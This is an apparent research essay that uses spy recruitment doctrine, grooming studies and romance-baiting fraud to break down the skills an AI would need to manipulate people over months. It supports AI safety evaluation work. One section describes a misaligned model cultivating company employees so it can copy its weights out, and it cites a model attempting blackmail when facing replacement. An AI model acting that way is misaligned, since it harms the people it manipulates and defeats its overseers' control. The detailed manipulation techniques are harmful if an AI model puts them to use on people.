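# Espionage recruitment and grooming as guides to the skills AI manipulation would need

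## What staged influence is and why it is broken into skills

A staged influence process is an effort to get one person to act for another's ends through a series of steps over weeks or months. Intelligence services use this process to recruit spies, child sexual abusers use it to reach victims and keep them silent, and fraud gangs use it to get people to put their savings into fake investments. The operator is the person, group or AI system doing the influencing, and the target is the person being influenced. AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, could run such a process, either at a criminal's direction or for an end that nobody gave it.

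### One conversation and many weeks

Many experiments on AI and influence measure the effect of a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, championship debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person for a children's charity than the fundraisers did.

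That is strong evidence about changing someone's mind in a quarter of an hour, but much weaker evidence about getting a person to do something forbidden or against their own interests, partly because nobody in these experiments could lose more than a pound. A spy risks far more. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, lists prison or death and, short of those, the loss of job, reputation and possibly family. Few people would accept such risks because of one good argument, so recruiters rely on incremental commitment, moving a target from small, harmless requests to larger ones. Burkett's example starts with a shared view that two countries need informal channels, moves on to an internal telephone directory, and only later reaches real secrets. He thinks this works because people want to stay consistent with what they have already done.

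The effects also faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect after about four and a half months. An operator who needs a target to keep acting for a year has to keep renewing the influence. Intelligence officers call this work handling, which means keeping a recruited person productive, loyal and undiscovered.

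Recruitment may also work through a different mechanism. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the volume of information it provided. Without restrictions, their systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the AI was limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. More facts seem unlikely to persuade someone to betray an employer, and in the human cases trust and obligation seem to matter far more. The participants were also strangers to whoever was persuading them, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Single conversations therefore can't show whether an AI system that excels at debate would also be a good recruiter.

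Researchers in neighbouring fields make the same distinction. *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*, a one-year study, distinguishes sexual solicitation, which is a one-off, one-way attempt, from cybergrooming, in which the abuser systematically builds a relationship. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticises AI persuasion research for often treating attitude change as a single end-point, and reports data from 770 Italian adults across four waves of conversations.

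*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around or degrades a person's capacity to reason. This includes deception but not coercion, which removes options by force. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers bribes, threats and outwardly rational arguments. The wider definition suits staged influence better, since a real operation may mix friendship, money, lies and sound advice. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics in a transcript is a poor way to measure skill.

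### Three human practices

In espionage the operator is a case officer, an intelligence officer who recruits and directs spies. Intelligence writers call the recruited person an "agent", but "source" avoids confusion with AI agents. Case officers learn a recruitment cycle of spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling a source, then passing the source to a colleague or ending contact.

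Grooming is the process by which an abuser selects a victim, gains access and trust, and prepares and conceals abuse. It can take days, weeks or years. *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic, 2021) describes grooming as fundamentally deceptive and divides it into five stages, the last of which comes after the abuse has begun.

Romance baiting is fraud that builds emotional trust over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry that criminal syndicates run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often using trafficked workers. The workers make contact and build trust, then senior staff take over to extract the money.

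Espionage recruitment, grooming and fraud are the best-documented examples of sustained manipulation that worked. Intelligence services have written down their doctrine, researchers have surveyed experts and survivors of grooming, and Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside the fraud business. There is no comparable record for AI systems. The same team's controlled comparison of an AI system with human operators, which they describe as the first of its kind, lasted only seven days.

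### Why a person might be the way in

An AI system that lacks the technical means to do some harm might obtain them through a person. For example, if it cannot break into a protected server, it could try to get help from an employee who already has access.

Dassanayake and colleagues apply this argument to AI companies, which often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. They worry about a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. Such a model might gain from copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a computer outside the company's control. Technical defences make this harder, but employees still make the final decisions, and many of them, at every level, talk to the model as part of their work. The paper sketches several ways the model could influence them. Some are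 quick, such as blackmail. In slower ones, the model earns credibility through months of useful help, until its requests for wider access seem sensible.

The argument holds even for a technically strong system, because a model that could defeat every software barrier would still meet safeguards that consist of a person saying yes or no. How likely any model is to try is a separate question, and the evidence on it is hard to use. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. That rate is strikingly high, but blackmail in a constructed scenario is a single move, so it is little evidence of whether a model could cultivate someone for three months.

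### From the whole act to its parts

Developers who want to deploy a model despite such worries need to explain why the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

The simplest claim a developer can make in a safety case is inability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) word this claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In other safety cases, developers accept that the system has the capability but argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early cases will rely on inability and that later ones mostly will not, because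 models will eventually improve enough to cross the capability thresholds.

An inability argument can be direct or indirect. A direct argument relies on the model failing at the whole task. For example, a developer might give a model hundreds of chances, in realistic conditions, to talk volunteers out of a password they have promised to protect. If the model almost never succeeds, the developer concludes that it could not do so in the office either. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that the developer might need 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task.

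An indirect argument concludes that a model cannot do a task because it lacks a skill the task requires. Suppose a model cannot keep track of what it told someone last week. A false identity has to stay consistent for months, so the developer concludes, without staging the full deception, that the model could not maintain one. This takes less work, but the argument holds only if nobody can do the task without the missing skill. Dassanayake and colleagues rate indirect arguments as generally weaker for that reason.

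Capability decomposition makes the indirect argument possible by splitting a complex act into component skills that researchers can test separately. Goemans and colleagues show the general procedure with cyberattacks. They begin with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims about particular attackers and targets. One of these concerns the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, for which they use a set of security puzzles as a proxy. Each step requires defending an assumption, for instance that the puzzles resemble real attacks closely enough.

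A further reason to test manipulation in parts is that, unlike a security puzzle, a full test could harm someone. A realistic test of staged influence would mean spending months bringing an unsuspecting person to act against their interests, and no ethics board should allow it. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in participants indefensible, and they measured small, low-stakes changes instead. Researchers can safely test whether a model remembers a biography, infers what someone believes or sticks to a plan. It is harder to determine whether the results add up to the ability to recruit a person.

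Breaking staged influence into skills is useful only if the list of skills is right. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three. Situational awareness is a system's understanding of what it is and where it is operating. Strategic planning covers long sequences of steps and recovery from setbacks. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. They present this as an initial list, and it looks incomplete when compared with human cases. It has no separate entry for choosing the right target or for keeping a person loyal after the first compromising act, though the recruitment cycle gives each its own stage. Working backwards from what successful operators had to do should produce a better list, or at least one whose gaps are easier to see.

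### A tool for someone else, or an aim of its own

Two situations tend to run together in discussions of AI manipulation, and they call for different skills.

In the first case, a person uses a model as a tool. A fraud gang already has a goal, a supply of names, bank accounts, fake trading sites and people who know when to ask for money. It may want the model only for fluent, patient, affectionate conversation in a language its workers do not speak. If the model forgets a detail, somebody can supply it. The gang can also build scaffolding, which is software around a model that supplies memory, timing, tools or plans. A model with serious gaps may therefore still be very useful. The relevant measure is how much more the criminals can do with the model than without it. Goemans and colleagues frame their cyber claims the same way, asking whether a model would lift an unskilled attacker to the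 level of a more skilled one.

In the second, the model pursues an aim that its developers and users did not give it. With no gang to make up for the skills it lacks, the model would have to identify a useful person among those it happens to talk to and carry a plan across conversations that it may not remember. It would also have to hide the effort from the company that runs it and can read its logs. Any scaffolding it had would be what its deployers had installed for other purposes. Situational awareness may be indispensable here, although the fraud gang's chatbot hardly needs it.

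Evidence about one situation therefore applies only partly to the other. When Gressel and colleagues tested an AI system against human operators, they gave the system its role and configured it to text like a person. Their result is directly relevant to misuse, but it shows at most that a misaligned model could manage one component, building trust by text. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues fall between the two situations, since the researchers gave the model a covert goal but, in one condition, let it choose its own methods.

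An inability argument can therefore succeed for one situation and fail for the other. A model that cannot plan more than an afternoon ahead may be unable to recruit anyone for its own purposes but still be highly effective when a fraud compound uses it.

### Limits of the comparison

Human operators have bodies, money and institutions behind them, all of which a language model lacks. CIA trainers teach case officers always to bring food and drink to a meeting, even a short talk in a moving car, because, as Burkett explains, hospitality creates a sense of obligation. The Soviet Union paid Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, an estimated $2.7 million. American recruiters in the Second World War had instructions to make a prospective source feel from the start that a powerful organisation was behind the approach.

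Some operators can threaten as well. Police can offer an informant a choice between cooperation and jail, and an abuser may have authority over a child as a coach or a relative. Threats may matter less than they do in fiction, at least in espionage. Burkett reports that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced sources are resentful and do as little as they can. But a model that could neither pay nor threaten would still have fewer means of influence than almost any human operator.

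The comparison is closest for romance baiting, which runs almost entirely on text, with a stand-in or a faked image for the rare video call. But even these gangs spend money, letting victims withdraw early "profits" to convince them that the investment works. The comparison is weakest for grooming, because Winters and colleagues limit their definition to in-person abuse, and because the victims are children, whose judgement and dependence on adults make them a poor guide to how a trained engineer would respond.

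The records overrepresent operations that were discovered. Burkett's figures on why people spy come from 104 Americans who were caught. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of romance-baiting perpetrators. The most careful operators are probably missing from the files, and so are most of the approaches that failed early, when a target stopped replying. Without those failures for comparison, it is hard to know which steps caused the successes and which were merely customary.

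Hindsight also makes the record look more orderly than the events were. Winters and colleagues report that people who learn of abuse tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it from the earlier behaviour. Winters and colleagues also decline to define grooming as a wholly conscious process, since the evidence does not show that every offender plans it and some may not recognise their own motives until late. Stages drawn up afterwards can make conduct look like a strategy, so a list of skills based on them may include "long-term planning" as a requirement even though some offenders never had a plan.

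## How intelligence services recruit sources: doctrine, memoirs and case files

CIA trainers teach a recruitment cycle that begins with something analysts or policymakers want to know. The case officer's job is to find a person who can supply that information. Burkett describes the cycle's six steps in order, and at each one the officer must learn or bring about something before the next makes sense.

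### The six steps

Spotting means identifying someone who might have the information a service wants. At this stage the service needs only a name and a plausible reason to think the person might have it, and most people it spots are probably never recruited.

In assessing, the officer checks that guess and has to learn whether the person has "placement and access", meaning a position near the information and a practical way of getting it. The officer also starts to work out what the person wants, where they are vulnerable and whether they would suit secret work. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, lists databases, surveillance and go-betweens among the means of assessment. He also warns that the target is at risk, because their own country's security service may notice the interest before they have agreed to anything.

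During development, the officer builds a relationship with the target. In Burkett's account, the officer goes from associate to friend to confidant, until the target feels that perhaps nobody else understands them so well. The officer uses this closeness to learn where the target feels undervalued and how they react to small requests. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its recruiters to work by half-suggestions, let the other person make concrete proposals, and keep a way out in case of refusal. An officer who has done all this should have a fair idea of the target's answer before asking them to become a source.

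Recruitment is the point when the target agrees to spy. Burkett sees free riding as an obstacle, since a person may hate their government and still prefer to let others take the risks. He advises officers to present the offer as a short-lived chance to act on beliefs the target has already voiced. Officers also learn to begin their pitch with the benefits, though Burkett doubts that more than a few could explain why.

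Handling lasts as long as the source is useful. The officer trains the source to travel and communicate safely, sets tasks and collects the results, while the source keeps the ordinary job that provides access. According to Burkett, many sources burn out or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact. He suggests judging an officer's influence by how the source behaves, such as whether the source reveals where a report came from or admits to not knowing something. Petkus describes a conflict built into handling, because headquarters always has more questions, and answering them may push a source beyond the files he would normally see, which makes discovery more likely.

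In the last step, the service either hands the source over to another officer or ends the contact. In a handover, the source has to accept the new officer's authority too. How a service ends a relationship also affects people it has not yet approached. After the Soviet authorities caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence colonel who had spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6, CIA officers argued in a May 1963 memorandum that the agency needed to show concern for him. According to Petkus, they reasoned that future sources might otherwise conclude that the CIA abandoned its people.

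### Why people agree to spy

Case officers commonly explain sources' motives with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Petkus cites a reference work that traces the term to the KGB, the Soviet security service. Compromise means blackmail or some other hold over the target, and ego covers vanity, resentment and the wish to get back at an employer. Burkett's examples of ideology include Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years for no pay beyond her American salary.

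Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful, partly because people spy for mixed motives. Penkovsky described himself as a soldier for freedom, but he also asked for a general's commission in the US Army and wanted a photograph of himself in American uniform. Petkus therefore suspects that wounded pride was a large part of his motive. A debt or a grievance also doesn't explain very well why someone keeps spying for decades, even if it explains how they began.

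His larger complaint is that officers who think in terms of MICE look for weaknesses and then try to control the source through them. He quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer, who had often seen American colleagues stop a source's money to enforce discipline. Felix thought this reduced the source to a pensioner, who then often supplied highly unreliable information. Money can give an officer control, though. L. C. Moyzisch, who handled the British ambassador's valet in Ankara for the Germans during the Second World War, wrote that he gained a certain power over the man by slowly counting out the cash, which turned out to be counterfeit.

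Burkett objects that coerced sources work grudgingly and are dangerous to the case officer, who may be breaking the law of the country where they meet and has little protection if the source turns violent or changes sides. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), a study for the US Defense Department, suggests that successful coercion has become rare. Among 173 known American offenders, it found no case after 1980 in which coercion was the only or main motive. Before then, foreign services had threatened relatives overseas and set sexual traps. Failed attempts at blackmail would not appear in the study's data.

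Herbig's figures also show that the importance of money, the M in MICE, has varied widely. Burkett cites her finding that money was the sole motive for 47% of Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, and for 74% of those who began in the 1980s. He does not mention her figures for the years after 1990, which would have helped his argument. In that period, money was the sole motive for 7%, while 57% acted solely out of loyalty to another country or cause. These later percentages are based on few cases, since the 7% is a single person.

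Burkett proposes replacing MICE with six principles from *Influence*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The principles, abbreviated RASCLS, are reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

Reciprocation is the sense of obligation that a favour creates. An officer might help with a visa or another minor problem, which also provides a reason to meet again. A concession can create the same obligation, so people are more willing to grant a modest request if the officer has just dropped a larger one. Authority can come from official status or from knowing more about the operation than the source does. Scarcity is the added appeal of an opportunity that may soon disappear, and liking comes from similarity and praise. Social proof is the reassurance of seeing other people do the same thing. Spies seldom see others spying, so the officer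 has to supply that reassurance by mentioning earlier sources and by representing an organisation that approves.

Commitment and consistency is the principle behind moving from small requests to large ones. Burkett gives an example from the Korean War, in which Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to concede that life in the United States was not perfect. They then had the men write the concession down, expand on it and defend it. Some eventually claimed on film to have dropped germ bombs, and for a while many of them believed they had committed war crimes. Burkett says this did not work on every prisoner. The airmen were also captives, so the method may not work as well on people who can break off contact.

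The case of Pyotr Popov shows what the six principles add to MICE. Popov, a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence, sold secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953 because he was supporting both a wife and a mistress. Under MICE, his motive was money. Burkett thinks his attachment to his case officer, George Kisevalter, also mattered. Kisevalter strongly reminded Popov of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime, and Burkett sees both liking and authority in that resemblance. Kisevalter also helped Popov look competent at his official job and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed Russia's peasants. Some of this depended on Kisevalter's background as a Russian émigré from St Petersburg (The Weekly Standard, *Spy vs. Spy*, 2004), which training could not have given another officer.

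It is hard to say how much RASCLS improves recruitment, because Burkett doesn't compare officers who apply the principles with officers who don't. Cialdini tested his ideas in field experiments, but the story Burkett borrows from him is about a Boy Scout who sold Cialdini two chocolate bars, which is a much smaller request than treason. The categories are also broad. Most friendly working relationships involve favours, some liking and some authority, so these are easy to find in a successful case afterwards.

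### Aldrich Ames and Victor Cherkashin

In 1967 the CIA accepted Aldrich Ames for training as a case officer, whose job is to recruit and handle spies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), a psychological assessment placed him at the low end for the qualities the work requires, and he seemed more of a loner than a recruiter. In Ankara, his first foreign post, his superiors decided that he was unsuited to fieldwork. He did far better in New York between 1976 and 1981, where he handled two important Soviet sources. By 1985 he had money troubles, two drunken incidents on his security file and no promotion since 1982. He would have been an obvious target for KGB recruiters, but he approached the KGB himself.

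In April 1985 Ames contacted the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell information for $50,000. He intended to do it once, to avoid bankruptcy. Because he volunteered, the KGB didn't have to spot him, and the information he brought helped it begin assessing him by showing what he had access to. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, still had to worry that Ames might be a dangle, a false volunteer sent by another service. Petkus points out that the recruitment cycle assumes an officer who chooses the target, so volunteers, known as walk-ins, raise different problems.

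Cherkashin paid the $50,000 and set about turning the sale into a lasting relationship. According to the memoir that Burkett quotes, he made no threats and told Ames that the KGB's only real concern was his safety and that it would follow any rules Ames set. Then he argued that the KGB could not protect Ames without knowing who inside the KGB might report him to the CIA. Ames took out a notepad and wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union.

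On this account, Cherkashin completed most of the cycle's developing and recruiting stages in a single conversation. Burkett attributes the result to flattery and to a sense of partnership between the two men. The argument about safety probably mattered more, because it was largely true. A Soviet officer working for the CIA could have exposed Ames, and Ames, as a CIA officer, knew it. He therefore had a selfish reason to betray such officers, and Cherkashin noticed that reason and presented it as an offer of help.

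Ames went on spying for almost nine years. He later acknowledged that by May 1989 the KGB had set aside $900,000 for him on top of what it had already paid, which must have made it harder for him to stop. Cherkashin left Washington in 1986 and was absent for most of this period. Ames met Soviet officers in Vienna, Bogotá, Caracas and Rome, and after 1991 he worked for the SVR, the Russian service that succeeded the KGB. A personal bond with Cherkashin therefore cannot explain why the arrangement lasted.

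The handlers were less successful at keeping Ames inconspicuous. His salary was under $70,000, but he paid cash for a $540,000 house and drove a new Jaguar to work. Even so, the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

Accounts of the first few months conflict. Ames claimed that the secrets he sold at the start were worthless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ames Valuable, Soviet Handler Says*, Cherkashin disagreed, saying those secrets had identified two KGB officers in the embassy who were working for the Americans. Accounts of the larger betrayal are also hard to reconcile. *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024), by the Washington broadcaster WETA, reports that Ames met a Soviet official unprompted in June 1985 and handed over documents that identified more than ten top-level sources. Ames also recalled realising, after what he had meant as a single deal, that he had "crossed a line" and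 could never step back.

If Ames is right about his state of mind, his first act may have committed him before Cherkashin had said much. The case would then support the idea that people feel bound by what they have already done, but Cherkashin would have played a smaller part than he describes in his memoir. Both men had reasons to shape their accounts, and without a recording nobody can settle how much the conversation influenced Ames.

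### Recruitment through job adverts

Popov and Ames both dealt with case officers in person, but a newer method may require no meeting. On 3 June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence (MI5, 2026). *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes intelligence officers and their affiliates who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or personnel firms and claim to be based outside China. The steps they follow roughly match the recruitment cycle.

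| Step | What the recruiter does | Nearest stage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Job advert | Advertises for defence or foreign policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork | Spotting |
| CV screening | Ranks applicants by their likely access to sensitive information | Spotting and assessing |
| Interview | Asks about government contacts or, with military applicants, about their unit and base | Assessing |
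| Trial report | Sets a report on a topic such as trade or China's foreign relations | Assessing and developing |
| Further requests | Explains that the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app | Recruiting |
| Payment | Pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, and may offer more for sensitive material | Handling |

Every step in the table can happen entirely online. Recruiters who hold interviews do so virtually, and the money comes through payment platforms, bank transfers or cryptocurrency, often from an account in a stranger's name. Only the Canadian edition of the Five Eyes bulletin mentions a physical meeting. In it, Canada's security service gives a general account of how foreign services recruit online, in which the target writes the early reports for payment and may then meet the supposed clients, virtually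 or in person in a foreign country.

Job adverts make spotting much less work, because candidates come forward themselves and attach a record of where they have worked. A case officer at an embassy reception can cultivate only a few people at a time, and a bad choice may waste months. Someone reading applications can discard most of them at no risk. There are thousands of such adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

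There may also be no clear moment of recruitment. In Burkett's cycle the target agrees to spy, whereas here the target agrees to write a report, then a better informed one, and may never learn which government is paying. The Canadian service says that recruiters may conceal their true affiliation so that the target can plausibly deny having known. The process is easier to begin than a conventional recruitment because the target never has to decide to become a spy. It may also be more fragile, because a candidate can expose the pretence by asking for a physical address or a company history.

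Friendship hardly appears in the bulletin, although the agencies say that Chinese officers try to build long-term relationships. The method they describe relies on pay and gradually larger requests, whereas the OSS told its recruiters, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. The methods may differ because the services want different things. Burkett's article is about sources who risk prison or death for years. A freelance analyst who passes on unpublished views about trade policy risks less and provides less, though the agencies warn that even unclassified material can become valuable when combined with other reports. The bulletin is therefore good evidence that a recruiter can obtain modest breaches of confidence without meeting anyone, but much weaker evidence that the same method could recruit a source like Ames.

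It is also a public warning that includes little of the evidence behind it. The agencies give no success rate and name no cases, although they say that investigations have led to prosecutions, dismissals and lost security clearances. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such espionage claims as "pure fabrication", as Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) notes. The Canadian advice on recognising a false recruiter mentions spelling mistakes, broken links and a youthful photograph beside a senior job title. These are signs of careless work, and better recruiters presumably leave fewer of them.

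### What the records leave out

Training doctrine shows what instructors teach, which may differ from what good recruiters do. The CIA calls its most successful officers "natural recruiters". Burkett says that trainers do not understand this talent well and assume people are born with it, so they miss chances to develop it in others. The official steps could therefore omit some of the most important skills. Ames's career also suggests this, since his instructors judged him a strong trainee, but his superiors in Ankara had given up on him as a field officer within three years.

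Memoirs can overstate the recruiter's skill, since a retired officer has every reason to credit himself. The subtitle of Cherkashin's *Spy Handler* calls him the man who recruited Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, although both had volunteered. Ehrman (2005), reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, suspects some "chest-thumping". But Ehrman also reports that Cherkashin admits Ames came to him unsought, and that Cherkashin thinks services recruit very few spies because most recruit themselves. These admissions are among the more believable parts of the book, because a professional recruiter gains little by making them.

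Case files allow a rough check. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), the latest edition we found, covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 to 2015. She could establish for 207 of them whether they had volunteered.

| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Recruited by family or a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
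| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |

In total, volunteers make up 58% of these cases, and foreign services recruited about 28%. In the 2008 edition, Herbig put the share of volunteers among those who began after 1990 at 67%. The 2017 edition, which covers more cases and a wider range of offences, gives 59% for the same period.

A sizeable minority came to spying through someone they already knew. Harold Nicholson, a former CIA officer in prison for selling secrets to Russia, trained his 22-year-old son Nathan during prison visits in 2006 to act as his go-between. Nathan then met Russian handlers in several countries and collected $47,000. A father doesn't have to spot his son or build trust from scratch, so the opening steps of the recruitment cycle were mostly unnecessary. The Russians, who had already dealt with Harold, didn't have to find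 the new courier themselves.

The data probably overstate the share of volunteers, because volunteers are much easier to catch than people whom a patient foreign officer has selected, trained and kept quiet for years. Many volunteers begin by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they are most likely to approach. It also poses as a foreign buyer. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, attracted attention by posting about a trip to Belarus. An undercover FBI agent courted him online for five months and went on several dates with him. The FBI then sent him a letter from a fictitious Russian, and within hours he offered to help.

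Her 2017 figures also include people who leaked to journalists or broke export laws, who may never have needed a foreign recruiter. Both problems inflate the share of volunteers. But Cherkashin, who saw sources from the receiving side before any American investigator had found them, also thought most were volunteers.

The recruitment cycle fits only a minority of the known American cases. It works better as a description of what an officer has to do when nobody volunteers, which affects any list of skills drawn from it. Spotting and developing look essential in the training material, but the KGB got Ames without much of either. It needed someone who could recognise a genuine offer and keep giving Ames reasons to continue. Those abilities might be enough for an operator who would accept any source. An operator who needs the help of a particular engineer at a particular company can't count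 on that engineer volunteering, and would have to do the earlier work as well.

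## How grooming unfolds: expert ratings, survivor surveys and chat records

Most accounts of espionage recruitment come from the operators, whereas grooming research relies mainly on adults who were abused as children, academics and clinicians who study offenders, and police or volunteers who posed as children online. *Sexual Grooming Behaviors* (Winters, 2023), a presentation to Vermont legislators, lists three goals of grooming: gaining the child's initial "cooperation", reducing the risk of disclosure or detection, and improving the chance of further abuse. An abuser might achieve the first in a single encounter, but the other two take continuing effort.

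### Five stages and 18 experts

By 2020 researchers had proposed many models of grooming, but nobody had validated one. *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) tested a five-stage model of in-person grooming. In the first stage, victim selection, the abuser looks for a child with unmet emotional needs or little supervision. The abuser then gains access to the child and isolates them from other people. In the third stage, trust development, the abuser wins over the child and often the adults nearby. Next comes desensitisation, in which the abuser gradually gets the child used to sexual content and physical contact. In the last stage, post-abuse maintenance, the abuser keeps the child from telling anyone so that the abuse can continue. Some earlier models left out victim selection or maintenance, which correspond to spotting and handling,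 two separate steps in the espionage cycle.

The researchers searched 1,363 sources, found 51 relevant articles and books, and extracted 77 behaviours that those works associate with grooming. They then contacted the people who had written them. Of the 44 they could reach, 18 completed a survey, rating each stage and each behaviour from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant). The researchers kept an item if at least 14 of the 18 experts (78%) rated it 3 or 4. All five stages passed, with 16 or 17 votes each. Of the 77 behaviours, 42 passed, and for 39 of those, most experts chose the stage the researchers had expected.

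This procedure tests content validity, which is whether the parts of a model belong to the concept it is meant to describe. It can't show that abusers do these things, that they do them in this order, or that doing them helps. Experts could agree completely about a process that seldom happens. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the behaviours came from literature written by the people judging them.

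Winters and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have endorsed items because they already knew them from theory. They reply that the panel rejected almost half the list, which suggests that its members were thinking about real cases. That reply is fair for the behaviours but weaker for the stages, because all five passed and nobody asked the experts to propose their own.

The small number of experts also makes the list's cutoff uncertain. Seven behaviours got in with exactly 14 votes and another seven missed by one. The highest and lowest votes are more informative. All 18 experts considered affection relevant to grooming, but only three said the same of physical force. These experts, at least, see grooming mainly as a way of getting compliance without force.

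### What survivors report

The 42 behaviours became a questionnaire, the Sexual Grooming Scale, which asks adults who experienced abuse whether each one happened to them. In a pilot with 115 adults, 99% reported at least one behaviour and the average was 15 behaviours (Jeglic, Winters and Johnson, 2022, *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*). A later survey of more than 1,000 survivors produced almost the same result, with an average of 14.25 and individual totals from 0 to 36 (Jeglic, 2024, *New Study Finds that Sexual Grooming Present in 99% of all Cases*).

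Older research gives much lower figures. Winters and colleagues cite two studies, from 1978 and 1998, for an estimate that 30% to 45% of child sexual abusers groom their victims. It seems unlikely that abusers have changed this much, and the figures measure different things. The older estimate is a share of offenders, whom Jeglic says researchers historically divided into groomers and non-groomers. She would replace that division with a continuum. The newer figure is based on survivors who recognise at least one item on a list of 42.

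That threshold is very easy to pass. Nine of the items describe the child or the child's circumstances, and one of these is being compliant or trusting of adults. In the study by Jeglic and colleagues, 65% of survivors chose that item, as did 77% of people with no history of abuse. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many abusers set out to manipulate a child. *Prevalence and pattern of child sexual abuse among secondary adolescents*, a survey of secondary school pupils in Nigeria, found grooming in 54% of cases. Both the population and the questionnaire were different, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap.

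The comparison group in the study by Jeglic and colleagues is much more useful than the headline percentage. The researchers recruited 411 survivors and 502 people with no history of abuse through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The comparison group answered a reworded questionnaire about the adult man they had spent the most time with as children. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to choose a relative, someone outside the family such as a family friend, or a community figure such as a coach or teacher. Survivors reported an average of 13.68 behaviours, and the comparison group reported 6.78.

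| Stage | Behaviours on the scale | Average among survivors | Average in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim selection | 9 | 3.34 | 2.05 |
| Gaining access and isolation | 5 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Trust development | 10 | 4.06 | 3.07 |
| Desensitisation | 10 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| Post-abuse maintenance | 8 | 2.02 | 0.35 |

An ordinary relationship between a man and a child included almost seven "grooming behaviours" on average, so any one of them is weak evidence of abuse by itself. Trust development distinguishes the groups poorly. About 72% of survivors described the abuser as charming, nice or likeable, and 75% of the comparison group said the same of their chosen adult. The large gap in desensitisation is not very surprising, since sexual conduct towards a child is close to what defines abuse.

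Isolation is more revealing. Among survivors, 29% said that the abuser had separated them from friends and family, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Survivors were asked why the abuser might have selected them and how he might have gained their trust, which prompts people to look for a motive, while the comparison group was asked neutral questions about an adult spending time with them. But wording alone seems unlikely to produce such a large gap.

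Later studies apply the model to narrower groups. *An Analysis of Sexual Grooming in Cases of Child Sexual Abuse* surveyed 24 adults whose abusers were educators and found that they often reported behaviours from all five stages. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2025), in *Sexual Grooming Behaviors of Females Who Perpetrate Child Sexual Abuse*, studied 96 adults whose abusers were women. *The Psychological Impact of Experiencing Sexual Abuse Revictimization by a Different Perpetrator* took its 627 participants from a larger grooming survey on the paid-survey site Prolific. Such samples leave out anyone who does not regard the contact as unwanted or would rather not describe it to strangers. If successful grooming makes people less likely to see the contact as abuse, the surveys may miss some of the cases where it worked best.

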